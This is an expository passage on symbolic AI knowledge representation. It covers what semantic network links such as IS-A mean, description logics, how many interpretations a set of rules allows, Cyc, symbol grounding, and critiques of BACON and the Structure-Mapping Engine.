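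The diagram is the same in each case, but the code should be different. Under the first reading, a program told that the thing on the desk is a telephone and is black can infer that it falls under the node. Under the second reading, with "all", a program told only that the thing is a telephone can infer that it is black. If a program applies the second rule to a node meant in the first sense, it will infer that every phone in the building is black from a description of a single black phone.

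Woods called a link structural if it helps to say what a node stands for, and assertional if it makes a claim about a node that already stands for something. He said that researchers often confused the two, and gave the example "The dog that bit the man had rabies". Some systems stored this as two facts, one about biting and one about rabies, joined at the node for the dog. But "The dog that had rabies bit the man" produces exactly the same structure. The first sentence uses the bite to identify the dog and asserts that it had rabies, while the second does the reverse, and the stored structure doesn't record this difference. Woods suggested a separate link, called EGO, to record what each node was created to represent.

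Woods also compared two links that look alike on the page. A HEIGHT link joins JOHN to 6 FEET, and a HIT link joins JOHN to MARY. The first gives the value of one of John's attributes, and the second reports something he did. Since John has only one height, a second HEIGHT link to 5 FEET should make the program report a contradiction, but a second HIT link to SUE should not, because John can hit more than one person. English speakers make this distinction without thinking about it, so a designer can forget to put it in the program. Woods wrote that it is "not sufficient to leave it to the intuition of the reader", because the machine must also have some way to treat the two links correctly.

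Even HEIGHT changes its meaning when the facts become slightly more complicated. A designer might record that John is more than 6 feet tall by putting "greater than 6 feet" at the end of the link, which then points to a condition on the value instead of the value itself. To record that John is taller than Sue, the network needs a node for each person's height, so that a link can compare them. If the designer makes these changes one at a time, as needed, routines written for the first meaning will still be running on links that have the third.

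In *Meaning and Links* (2007), Woods said that his ideas about networks apply equally to tables with columns, records with fields, and the classes of object-oriented programs. A column named ADDRESS in a customer database may hold the customer's home address or the delivery address. To find out which, the reader has to look at the routines that fill the column and the routines that print the parcel labels.

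### Brachman's two papers

Ronald Brachman worked through IS-A itself in *What is-a is and isn't* (1983). He catalogued the common interpretations of the link and pointed out differences between systems that looked very similar on the surface. Between two general concepts alone, he found at least six uses:

- subset and superset
- generalization and specialization, where being one thing implies being the other
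- "is a kind of"
- conceptual containment, where one idea is part of the definition of another, as "polygon" is part of "triangle"
- a restriction on the value of some attribute, as when an elephant's trunk must be a cylinder
- the relation between a set and its prototype, such as all elephants and the typical elephant.

An IS-A link from an individual such as Clyde is a separate case. Brachman proposed breaking IS-A into its components and using those as the basic links in future systems, so that designers would have to say which one they meant.

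Two years later, Brachman published "I Lied about the Trees", about what happens when a system treats every link as a statement about what is typical. The title comes from a riddle. What is big and gray, has a trunk, and lives in the trees? The answer is an elephant, and the person asking lied about the trees. Many systems of the time let a designer do something similar. A node below ELEPHANT inherits grayness, but the designer can cancel that for a particular kind of elephant and put in another colour. This is convenient because almost every general statement about elephants has exceptions, such as elephants that have lost a leg or have no tusks.

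Brachman objects that if a designer can cancel any property, then no property defines anything. A designer could enter GIRAFFE IS-A ELEPHANT, cancel the trunk, the tusks and the grayness, and add a long neck. The program would have no basis for rejecting the entry, because being an elephant doesn't guarantee a trunk or anything else. For the same reason, the program can't conclude anything for certain about an animal from the fact that it is an elephant. It also can't conclude from an animal's properties that it is an elephant, because no set of properties in the network is sufficient.

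A system needs to represent what is typical separately from what is true by definition. Nobody can write down a definition of an elephant, so a program that can't define elephants is no worse off than people are. But triangles and black telephones do have definitions. The concept of a black telephone covers only telephones that are black, and a program that allows one that isn't black has lost the concept.

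Exceptions also cause trouble when two of them conflict. Sowa (1987), in *Semantic Networks*, gives the standard example, the "Nixon diamond". Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. A program that searches upwards from NIXON and stops at the first answer will call him a pacifist if it follows the Quaker link first and a non-pacifist if it follows the Republican link first, so its answer can depend on the order in which the links were entered. According to Sowa, many developers responded by adopting more systematic logics for handling defaults, which can guarantee that the whole network stays consistent.

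### Links that come with rules

Brachman built on Woods's approach in a system called KL-ONE, which led to a family of formal languages now usually known as description logics. Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, calls them terminological because they are mainly for defining terms. Their designers state which conclusions each type of link allows, and anyone who writes a program for the language has to follow those rules.

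Sowa's KL-ONE example defines a trailer truck. Leaving out the parts about weight and capacity, the definition is:

TrailerTruck(x) ⇔ Truck(x) and x has a trailer as a part and x has 18 wheels

The double arrow means "exactly when", so the program can use the definition in both directions. If a vehicle is recorded as a trailer truck, the program can infer that it has 18 wheels. If a truck is recorded as having a trailer and 18 wheels, the program can infer that it is a trailer truck. For concepts such as ELEPHANT that have no definition, the designer uses a single arrow, which means that every elephant is a mammal but leaves open what else it takes to be an elephant.

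The best-known description logic is now the Web Ontology Language, whose abbreviation is OWL. (It is unrelated to the older OWL that treats symbols as strings of characters.) It replaces IS-A with several links:

| What the author wants to say | Link in OWL | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clyde is a member of the elephants | type | If x has type C, and C is a subclass of D, then x has type D |
| Elephants are a subclass of mammals | subClassOf | If C is a subclass of D, and D of E, then C is a subclass of E |
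| Triangles are, by definition, three-sided polygons | equivalentClass | Members of either class are members of the other |
| Elephants are typically gray | none | none |

OWL has no rule that chains two "type" links together, so a program can record that Clyde is an elephant and that the elephant is a species without concluding that Clyde is a species. The drawback, in the last row, is that basic description logics have no place for a statement with exceptions, because new information never removes an old conclusion. Some versions add defaults, but these can conflict, as in Nixon's case. The designers also keep the languages fairly weak so that programs can work out the consequences in a reasonable time. Sowa says that most applications of OWL use only a small part of it, which Aristotle's syllogisms could express.

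People don't always use the right links even when they are available. WordNet is a large database of English words, and one of its main links goes from a narrower meaning to a more general one. *Some Semantic Corrections and Additions to WordNet 1.7* reports 335 corrections of meaning, made while loading WordNet's nouns into a knowledge base that separates subclasses from instances. Of these, 146 changed the kind of link. Some of the generalization links also had to be converted into instance-of links, because the thing at the lower end was an individual and not a class.

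### When the role is clear but the word is wrong

A tester can write down the complete inferential role of a symbol and still find that it matches the word poorly. *Ontological Analysis of Taxonomic Relationships* (Guarino and Welty, 2000) deals with hierarchies in which the rule for the subclass link is clear but the link joins the wrong classes. Making ORGANIZATION a subclass of GROUP-OF-PEOPLE sounds harmless in English but is a typical mistake. If a group is just its particular members, it becomes a different group when one of them leaves, whereas a company is still the same company after a clerk resigns. A program that contains both the link and the rule about groups will conclude that the clerk's resignation has created a new company.

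Every step of that reasoning follows the stated rules, so checking the code against the rules won't reveal the error. Finding it requires knowing that companies outlive their staff. Guarino and Welty propose that the author state, for each class, whether its members stay the same thing when their parts change, so that a program can flag a link between two classes with incompatible answers. This catches some errors, but it depends on the author answering correctly, which the program can't check.

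The same is true of GOAL in Norvig's final version, where its role is now completely explicit. A goal is a condition that has to be in the state when the plan ends. That is enough to deserve the name for a reader who wants a list of moves to carry out personally, but not for one who expects the program to respond if the boy walks home at ten o'clock, because by then it has returned its list and stopped. Reading the code can't show which of these readers is using the word properly.

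The check also takes more work as programs grow. A symbol's role depends on all the code that uses it, so a new routine can change an old symbol's role without anyone editing the code where it first appears. A tester can read all of a one-page program. Khabaza warned his students that the larger and more complex a knowledge base is, the harder its behaviour is to predict, even when the individual links are easy to understand. In a large system, the tester will probably have to limit the trace to the few symbols that matter most to the claim of transparency, such as HARMFUL or APPROVED.

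## Counting the other meanings the rules allow

A tester who has traced a symbol through the code knows what the program can do with it. The tester can then ask what else the symbol could mean without changing the program's behavior. A person who reads ABOVE thinks of one relation, but the rules that mention ABOVE may be true of many others.

An interpretation assigns a thing to each symbol that names a thing, and a relation to each symbol that names a relation. If it makes all the rules and facts true, it is a model of them, in the logical sense of the word. A conclusion follows from the rules and facts exactly when it is true in every model. If a statement is true in some models and false in others, the rules and facts don't determine whether it is true, even if the names make the answer seem obvious.

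### Three blocks in a stack

Suppose a program stores facts about three blocks, a, b and c, and has one relation symbol, ABOVE. In logic, a relation between two things is the list of ordered pairs it holds for. Three blocks make nine ordered pairs, including each block paired with itself, and each pair can be on or off the list. So there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations.

A designer who wants ABOVE to mean "above" might write three rules:

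```
1.  not ABOVE(x,x)
2.  if x and y are different, exactly one of ABOVE(x,y) and ABOVE(y,x) holds
3.  IF ABOVE(x,y) and ABOVE(y,z)  THEN  ABOVE(x,z)
```

A relation that obeys all three is called a strict total order, which means that it puts things in a single line. Here is how many relations survive as the designer adds the rules and then two facts:

| Added | Why the number falls | Relations left |
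|---|---|---|
| nothing | | 512 |
| Rule 1 | The three self-pairs must be off the list, which leaves six pairs free (2⁶) | 64 |
| Rule 2 | Those six pairs form three couples, with two choices for each (2³) | 8 |
| Rule 3 | Two of the eight go round in a circle | 6 |
| ABOVE(a,b) | Half of the six orders have b over a | 3 |
| ABOVE(b,c) | Only one order has a over b and b over c | 1 |

Before the last fact is added, the possible stacks, from the top, are a-b-c, a-c-b and c-a-b. Since c is above b in only two of them, a program with just the first fact can't determine whether c is above b.

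Adding both facts leaves a single relation, but this doesn't show that the rules can do the job of the relation's name, because the table assumes that a, b and c stand for particular blocks. If each of them can stand for any of the three blocks, there are 27 ways to assign them and 27 × 512 = 13,824 interpretations. Six of these are models, one for each order in which the blocks can be stacked.

The rules can also describe things other than blocks. If a is the First World War, b the Second World War and c the first Moon landing, and ABOVE means "earlier than", every rule and fact is true. They are also true of three suitcases if ABOVE means "heavier than", a is the heaviest and c is the lightest. The rules specify only that three things come in a certain order. The idea that the order is vertical comes from the English word "above".

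The stack and the wars are readings with the same pattern, so swapping one for the other never changes the program's answers. The choice between them matters only to someone who wants to know what the program is about. The stacks a-b-c and c-a-b have different patterns, and when the rules allow both, any user can run into a question the program can't answer.

### Adding rules until the names are unnecessary

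Some of the founders of logical AI thought the solution was to add more rules. In his "Naive Physics Manifesto" (1979), Patrick Hayes proposed that researchers write down in logic a large part of what everybody knows about the physical world, such as how liquids spread and what happens to unsupported objects, and work out later how a program would use it. He argued that small theories about toy worlds have too few axioms for each symbol, so they are true of all sorts of trivial things. In a dense theory, where many axioms tie each symbol to many others, far fewer interpretations are possible, and those that remain ought to look more and more like the everyday world.

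One more rule for the blocks gives an idea of how this works:

```
4.  IF ABOVE(x,y) and REMOVED(y)  THEN  FALLS(x)
```

If FALLS keeps its English meaning, ABOVE can no longer mean "heavier than", because taking away a light suitcase doesn't make a heavier one fall. But FALLS is a symbol too. Suppose a, b and c are court rulings, ABOVE(x,y) means that x relies on y, REMOVED means that a higher court has overturned the ruling, and FALLS means that the ruling is no longer good law. All four rules are true again. Rule 4 excludes the suitcase reading, but it also adds two symbols that the reader has to interpret. Hayes hoped that in a theory with thousands of axioms such coincidences would run out.

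McDermott supported the same programme two years after his attack on wishful names, in "Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation without Denotation!" (1978). The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to use interpretations to define truth for a formal language. McDermott wanted AI researchers to say what each symbol denotes and then check whether their rules are true under that interpretation. Unlike the count, this test uses only the interpretation the designer intended, to find rules that are false under it. For example, the rule that led to the conclusion that Clyde is a species is false if IS-A denotes "is a member of".

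### Wilks against McDermott

Yorick Wilks, who worked on machine translation, traced McDermott's changes of mind in a chapter of Fetzer's *Epistemology and Cognition* (1991). He agreed that inflated names give researchers a spurious satisfaction, but thought McDermott had blamed the wrong thing. For Wilks, the fault lies in failing to deliver while believing that one has, and renaming a node G1073 leaves a bad system just as bad. He used the term "Gensym Fallacy" for the belief that all is well logically once the names are arbitrary. Removing purpose from names also has no natural stopping point. Logicians call a certain truth table "material implication", but a purist might insist on "truth table mapping type 4" until somebody proves that the table captures implication, and then object to the word "truth".

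He argued mainly that axioms can't replace English, because somebody has to explain in English what the symbols denote. A logic whose symbols have no interpretation is, in his words, "just gibberish". He thought this would remain true unless neural networks one day offered another way to connect symbols to meanings.

Wilks is right that people need English to say what FALLS is meant to denote. This makes the count more useful, because it measures how much of that meaning is in the rules and how much is only in the accompanying English explanation.

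Wilks also argued that Tarski's methods don't suit language at all. A logician knows in advance which formulas are theorems, but nobody can list the meaningful sentences of English, since with enough ingenuity people can find a use for almost any string of words. McDermott had answered that he was only giving meanings to a program's internal structures. Wilks replied that if those structures map straightforwardly onto English sentences, they have the same problem. This objection is much weaker against a program that stacks blocks than against one that is supposed to understand whatever anyone types.

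By 1987 McDermott had changed his mind. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" he argued that the logical programme depends on most reasoning being deductive, and that most reasoning isn't. In an example Wilks quotes, McDermott finds an empty cup that was full of soda a while ago, and infers that his wife drank it. The inference is sensible but not deductive, because in some models of what he knows, a visitor drank the soda or somebody poured it down the sink. A tester therefore can't use model counts to judge whether a program's guesses are good. McDermott concluded that researchers can't write down the content of knowledge first and leave the process that uses it until later.

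Wilks, who had never held McDermott's earlier view, welcomed the conversion and wrote that he was trying not to be sour about it. But he thought McDermott's reasons were poor. A logician can always make the inference deductive by adding a premise, such as that if the wife was in the house between the two times, she drank the soda. But this moves the difficulty to the premise, which is false in any house with visitors, since one of them may have drunk it.

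Wilks also warned that AI programs "do not always work by means of the formalisms that decorate them". His example was SYSTRAN, which translated Russian into English and nominally ran on a simple set of grammar rules. Over nearly thirty years its developers had added about half a million patches for particular strings of Russian, and Wilks believed that these accounted for most of its success. A tester who counted the models of the grammar would therefore learn little about what SYSTRAN did.

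### A limit that more rules can't remove

The mathematician Max Newman had found a general form of the problem in 1928, in an article about Bertrand Russell. Russell held that physics tells us only the structure of the outside world. Newman replied that physics would then tell us almost nothing except how many things there are, because given enough things, somebody can always make a relation with the required structure by listing pairs of them. For example, with a teacup, the Moon and a debt of five pounds, the list (teacup, Moon), (Moon, debt), (teacup, debt) is a strict total order, and it satisfies every rule and fact in the table. Russell wrote to Newman to concede the point.

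The same trick works on a theory of any length. The proof behind the renaming test kept the things fixed and changed the symbols, and this one does the reverse. Let *h* be a one-to-one swap that replaces each thing in a model with some other thing. Then reinterpret every symbol to match:

new ABOVE holds of h(x) and h(y) exactly when old ABOVE held of x and y

Every true rule stays true after the swap, because each thing takes the role of the thing it replaced. Adding more axioms doesn't prevent this, because the swap covers their symbols too.

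In "Models and Reality" (1980), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a related result, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. It implies that if a list of axioms in ordinary (first-order) logic has an infinite model, it also has infinite models of other sizes, so the axioms can't settle how many things they are about. Putnam argued that a theory could agree with every observation and still have unintended models. He also argued that we can't rule these out by adding that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, because that is just more theory, and words like "causes" need interpreting too.

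David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1984 that the world partly determines what words mean, because some classes and relations are more natural than others and so are better candidates for a word's meaning. A list of pairs that joins a teacup to a debt is a poor candidate whatever rules it satisfies. If Lewis is right, his argument rules out the strangest readings, but "earlier than" is as natural a relation as "above", so it doesn't help with the rivals a tester is likely to worry about. Another reply is that a causal link between a symbol and a block can constrain what the symbol means even if the theory doesn't describe the link. The tester then has to look outside the rules, at the sensors or clerks that connect symbols with things.

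### What Cyc's axioms left open

The largest test of the "more rules" approach is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Jack Copeland's *CYC* (1997) gives its initial budget as $50 million and its goal as a knowledge base containing a significant part of a 20th-century Westerner's common sense. Lenat (1995) counted about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms, or roughly ten axioms per concept.

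Cyc's builders expected the axioms to supply the meaning of a constant, their word for a symbol such as #$Bread. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a brochure from the company that now owns the system, credits Lenat's team with "formally axiomatizing" tens of millions of rules about the real world and common sense. It also claims transparency for Cyc by saying that machine learning can't explain its results and offering Cyc as the alternative.

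In OpenCyc, a free subset of the system, the axioms in the entry for #$Philosopher make it a specialization of #$Person and class it as a type of person by activity and by occupation. An English comment adds that philosophers habitually think about what is or might be and what we can know, but the comment is for human readers, and the inference engine can't use it. Unless other axioms mention #$Philosopher, the engine has no information that distinguishes philosophers from plumbers, who fit the same classifications.

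Cyc's builders put a lot of effort into narrowing meanings. Security researchers from the University of California who visited the company recorded in UC Davis' *Global Guard Meeting* (1999) that Cyc had 31 predicates for the English word "in". Unless each predicate has its own axioms, the 31 names distinguish meanings only in the reader's mind.

Nobody can count the models of a million axioms, but an outsider can sample them, by asking a question whose answer separates the intended reading from an odd one. If no answer comes, the axioms may still allow the odd reading. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt tried something like this in 1994. That year Lenat was telling WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that nearly every branch of AI had hit the same brick wall, a lack of common sense. Pratt went to see Cyc with a list of prepared questions. The programmer Hal Finney summarised his report in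 *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001), a message to a mailing list:

| Cyc had | Cyc lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Any connection between hunger and starvation |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

An object may or may not be bread, may or may not be food, and may or may not be drink, which makes eight combinations. The rule that bread is food removes the two in which the object is bread but not food. One of the remaining six is bread that is both food and drink. A rule that nothing is both food and drink would remove that combination and one other. According to Finney, Cyc didn't have such a rule, although few rules would seem more obvious to a person who reads the names FOOD and DRINK.

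The planet example works like the ABOVE example. If every diameter doubled, the planets' relative sizes would stay the same, so Cyc's facts would still be true. And with nothing to connect those facts, STARVATION could just as well mean tuberculosis, which people also die of.

Finney's impression was that most of Cyc's facts were connected only where two of them happened to mention the same concept, which is the opposite of the density Hayes had asked for. He was relying on Pratt's report and hadn't used the system himself, and Pratt had only a short session with it. A missing answer can also mean that the inference engine stopped searching too early. But according to Stanford Magazine, Pratt concluded that neither Cyc's reasoning nor its knowledge was as good as advertised, and he hardly got to his list of questions because they were plainly too hard for it.

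Cyc did better when its trainers could prepare. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other systems 300 pages of data each, then asked complicated questions about it. According to the company, Cyc scored more than all the others combined. Finney saw no conflict with Pratt's findings, because the trainers had entered the facts the questions were about, whereas nobody thinks to enter common sense.

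Rules can also be too strong, excluding the intended meaning instead of allowing extra ones. The journalist Clive Thompson reported in 2001 that Cyc had once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its builders had told it that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and it applied this to the statue. Similarly, a strict rule that nothing is both food and drink would prevent soup from counting as both. Copeland examined how Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha handled old philosophical problems, including the nature of substances, and found their solutions disappointing.

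Outsiders have had few chances to repeat Pratt's experiment. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) wrote that the AI community generally regards Cyc as an elaborate failure, and that its team would improve its standing by demonstrating a specific task that Cyc does visibly well. People could once read some of the axioms in OpenCyc, but Cycorp stopped distributing it in 2017.

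## Comparing a symbol with the things it should stand for

Extra axioms can't settle which things a program's symbols stand for, so the tester has to look at whatever connects the program to the world. In the payroll program, clerks make the connection by updating a woman's record when she moves house. In the three-rule heating program, somebody typed in a list of harmful actions and did not update it afterward. For each symbol that matters, the tester finds out who or what makes the connection and measures how well the symbol matches the things it should stand for.

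### How much of the harm is on the list

Suppose the heating program now knows 20 actions. An outside assessor who hasn't seen the program's HARMFUL list judges 8 of them harmful. The list has 5 actions, 4 of which the assessor also judged harmful.

| | Assessor calls it harmful | Assessor calls it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the HARMFUL list | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not on the list | 4 | 11 | 15 |
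| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Precision is the share of listed actions that are harmful, which is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that are on the list, which is 4 out of 8, or 50%. A tester needs both figures, because either is easy to raise alone. Listing all 20 actions gives a recall of 100%, but precision falls to 40% and the room stays cold. Listing only BURN-CHAIRS gives a precision of 100% but a recall of 12.5%.

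The designer can still prove that the program never does anything on its HARMFUL list. After adding a fact, the interpreter goes back to rule 1, so it reaches rule 3 only when rules 1 and 2 have nothing left to add. By then rule 2 has blocked every candidate on the list. No rule deletes a BLOCKED fact or adds to the HARMFUL list, so rule 3 always skips those candidates.

The proof is correct, and it would still be correct if the symbol were named G44. But it is only about the list, and four harmful actions, including BURN-BOOKS, are still among the 15 that the program may do. The program will do any of them that warms the room.

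The recall figure counts burning a book the same as blocking the flue, so a careful assessor would also record how bad each action is. The figure comes from only eight harmful actions, so if the 20 actions are a random sample of those the program will face, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The assessor may also be wrong. If a second assessor disagrees about three of the actions, no list can match both assessors, and the tester has learned how vague the word is.

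### What a sensor adds

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether a program's symbols could mean anything without a person to interpret them, and in 1990 he named this the symbol grounding problem. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) gives his comparison of a program to a book, whose words mean something only to its readers.

Harnad's best-known illustration is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. With great patience, someone who already speaks another language might decipher it. But someone trying to learn Chinese from it as a first language would look up one string of characters and find only more characters. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recounts that Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round.

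Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, an argument that a man could follow rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding any Chinese. But according to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle aimed his argument at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad aimed his only at symbolic programs and thought the problem he raised had a solution.

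His solution combines the two kinds of system. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes how it works:

1. The senses produce an iconic representation, a sort of analogue copy of what reaches the eye or ear. It lets the system judge how alike two inputs are.
2. The system reduces this copy to a categorical representation, which keeps only what it needs to identify a kind of thing.
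3. An elementary symbol, such as HORSE, becomes the name of that category.
4. The system builds its other symbols out of the elementary ones. In Harnad's example, a system that can pick out horses and stripes can define a zebra as a horse with stripes, and so recognise its first zebra.

The heating program allows a simple version of this comparison if the designer adds a thermometer and code that puts COLD(ROOM) in memory when the reading is below 18°C and removes it otherwise. Even if the designer then renames the symbols, so that COLD(ROOM) becomes G77(G30), a tester who knows no English can open a window, watch G77(G30) appear, light the stove and watch it disappear. This rules out the idea that the program is about job interviews, which fitted the original rules.

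A sensor doesn't guarantee a good match, though. If the thermometer hangs above the stove, the symbol tracks the temperature there, and the far corner of the room can freeze without the program recording that it is cold. The tester can measure the match as with the HARMFUL list, by carrying a second thermometer around the room on 20 occasions and counting how often the symbol was right.

HARMFUL is a harder case because no sensor detects harm. Following Harnad, the designer could build the symbol from parts that sensors can detect, for example by defining an action as harmful if it fills the room with smoke or carbon monoxide. Each part would then be grounded, but the definition would still be the designer's theory of harm, and it would miss harmful actions that produce neither, such as selling the blankets to buy coal.

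Researchers disagree about whether anyone has solved Harnad's problem. The roboticist Luc Steels declared it solved in the title of a paper. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* calls the problem ill-posed because it keeps symbolic AI's idea of a symbol system that somebody has already designed. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) argues that Harnad dealt mainly with physical reference and that none of the proposed solutions seems to explain how a machine's state can be *about* something.

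A tester can judge a claim of transparency without settling whether a symbol means anything to the machine. EMPLOYEE-0412 would fail Harnad's standard because it has no sensor and is linked to the woman in accounts through people. But the link is reliable, and anyone can check it by walking to her desk. For the tester, the more important question is whether such a link exists and somebody has measured it.

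### BACON and the tidy table

A symbol can also match the world perfectly and still give a false impression of the program, if the person who chose the symbols already did the hard part. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticized much AI research for this, saying it ignored perception by starting from representations that people had hand-coded. One of their main targets was BACON, a program that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others had built to find scientific laws in data.

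BACON's most famous result was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to go round. The method is simple enough to do by hand. If two columns of numbers rise together, divide one by the other. If one rises as the other falls, multiply them. If a column stays constant, report it as a law. Here it is with three planets, with the distance D and the period P both measured relative to the Earth's:

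| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The distance D and the period P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those, and the last column, D³/P², is constant. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period.

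BACON's steps would work just as well if the columns were headed G81 and G82, but somebody has to pick those two columns first. Kepler had many kinds of data that he could interpret in many ways, and he spent years on other ideas, such as fitting the planets' orbits between nested geometric solids. Chalmers and colleagues thought that BACON's designers had unintentionally used hindsight in choosing the program's data.

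BACON was meant both to explain how natural philosophers in the past had found their laws and to find new ones, according to *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, a Dutch article on the promises and disappointments of AI for scientific discovery. The tidy table seriously weakens the claim to explain past discoveries, because it leaves out most of what Kepler had to do. It weakens the claim about new laws less, since a chemist with two columns of fresh measurements and no idea how they are related could find the method useful.

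### The solar system and the atom

The other main target was the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, which finds analogies between two descriptions. It follows psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that an analogy carries over relations between things and largely ignores what the things are like. In an example from Gentner and Forbus (2025), Fido chased Fluffy and Fluffy chased Squeaky. Fido in the first event corresponds to Fluffy in the second because each did the chasing.

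Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, tried the program on Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Written out in lines, the input is:

```
Solar system
1. CAUSE(GRAVITY(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)), ATTRACTS(sun, planet))
2. CAUSE(AND(GREATER(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)),
             ATTRACTS(sun, planet)),
         REVOLVE(planet, sun))
3. GREATER(TEMPERATURE(sun), TEMPERATURE(planet))

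Atom
4. CAUSE(OPPOSITE-SIGN(CHARGE(nucleus), CHARGE(electron)),
         ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron))
5. GREATER(MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron))
6. REVOLVE(electron, nucleus)
```

SME pairs statements whose relations have the same name, such as GREATER with GREATER. Functions such as MASS can pair with different functions if they sit inside relations that match. The program then keeps only combinations in which each thing has one partner and the parts of paired statements are also paired. It assembles these into complete mappings and gives higher scores to mappings whose statements form a connected system, such as one linked by CAUSE.

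SME found three mappings. The best pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and scores 6.03. Another pairs the same objects but matches the difference in temperature with the difference in mass, and scores 4.04. The worst matches the sun's mass with the electron's and scores 1.87. Using the best mapping, SME copies line 2 across and infers that the nucleus's greater mass and its attraction cause the electron to revolve around it.

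Here is the same input in gensyms:

```
Solar system
1. G70(G52(G13(G05), G13(G79)), G41(G05, G79))
2. G70(G88(G61(G13(G05), G13(G79)), G41(G05, G79)), G35(G79, G05))
3. G61(G97(G05), G97(G79))

Atom
4. G70(G24(G66(G18), G66(G93)), G41(G18, G93))
5. G61(G13(G18), G13(G93))
6. G35(G93, G18)
```

A reader who knows no physics can quickly find the analogy. G41(G05, G79) lines up with G41(G18, G93), so G05 goes with G18 and G79 with G93. The two G35 statements, at the end of line 2 and in line 6, give the same result. The program should find the same three mappings, because it only checks whether names are identical. Falkenhainer and colleagues explain that their notation lets users name a relation's arguments for convenience, and that SME doesn't use those names.

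SME finds the analogy easily because whoever wrote the input used G41, or ATTRACTS, in both descriptions. Suppose another physicist had described the atom with HEAVIER, PULLS and CIRCLES. That description is equally true, but by SME's matching rules it shares only CAUSE with the solar system description, and the two CAUSE statements contain different names, so SME would find no analogy. Renaming every symbol consistently doesn't affect the program, but using two names where the author used one can prevent it from finding the analogy.

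Falkenhainer and colleagues tested how much SME's results depend on shared relation names by letting any relation match any other. In a smaller example comparing water flowing from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube, the number of possible pairings rose about fivefold, and the number of complete mappings roughly tripled to 26. Four of these tied for the top score. Two included the correct analogy, and the other two matched the difference in the containers' diameters with the difference in temperature. One inference was that the coffee's being liquid is greater than the ice cube's diameter. The researchers concluded that structure alone isn't enough to pick out a sensible analogy. Some of the sense in SME's results therefore comes from the person who chose the names.

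### Who won the argument

Chalmers and colleagues complained, in a passage that Gentner's group later quoted, that programs like SME use "very small representations that have the relevant information selected". The complaint is mostly right about the solar system example. The description does include an irrelevant line about temperature, which gives the program a wrong answer to avoid. But whoever wrote the description left out the Sun's colour, the moons, the comets and everything else an astronomer might mention, and put the physics in exactly the form the matching needs.

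Six years later, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They conceded that people had written the descriptions in some of their experiments, but denied ever claiming that SME "discovers" the analogy with the atom. In their view, discovery includes thinking of the solar system, and SME only compares two descriptions that it already has. They are right about SME, and their critics had attacked a claim the researchers hadn't made. However, the 1989 paper does use the word in "Discovering heat flow", the heading of its section on a larger program called Phineas.

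Phineas is also their best evidence. It starts with a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick in cold water, and it has no theory of heat. It then works as follows:

1. It tries to explain the changes with the physics it knows, and fails.
2. It searches its past examples for similar behaviour and finds one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal.
3. SME compares the two behaviours and pairs temperature with pressure.
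4. Phineas copies the explanation of liquid flow across, with temperature in place of pressure.
5. It looks for whatever could do the job of the pipe. It knows that an object in a liquid touches the liquid, so it proposes contact as the path.
6. It simulates the new theory to see whether it reproduces the original temperatures.

Phineas assembled the explanation of heat that SME matched, so nobody wrote it for SME. This contradicts the critics' claim that building representations can't be separated from using them, even in principle. Chalmers and colleagues could have known about Phineas, because it was in the 1989 paper they cited. The paper also reported that SME produced fewer spurious analogies from descriptions written by another program, GIZMO, than from many that people wrote by hand.

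The evidence isn't perfect, because people wrote Phineas's theory of liquid flow and the vocabulary of 174 relations and other predicates that it uses to describe everything. Someone also gave it a description of the brick's behaviour in that vocabulary. Phineas named its new theory PROCESS-1, which is more or less a gensym. Forbus and colleagues chose the English name heat-flow, which they say they use "for simplicity".

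Forbus and colleagues also criticized Copycat, the program that the critics offered as a better model. Melanie Mitchell, who later wrote about wishful mnemonics, built it with Douglas Hofstadter. Copycat solves letter puzzles, such as what *aabbcc* should become if *abc* becomes *abd*. It identifies *aa* as a group without being told, so it constructs part of its own description. But it relies on a network of concepts, and its designers specified by hand which concepts can stand in for which and how strong each link is. Forbus and colleagues called this exactly the kind of hand-tailoring that Copycat's defenders deplored. In a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Bruce Burns (1995) similarly pointed out that the designer also writes Copycat's codelets, the small routines that do its work.

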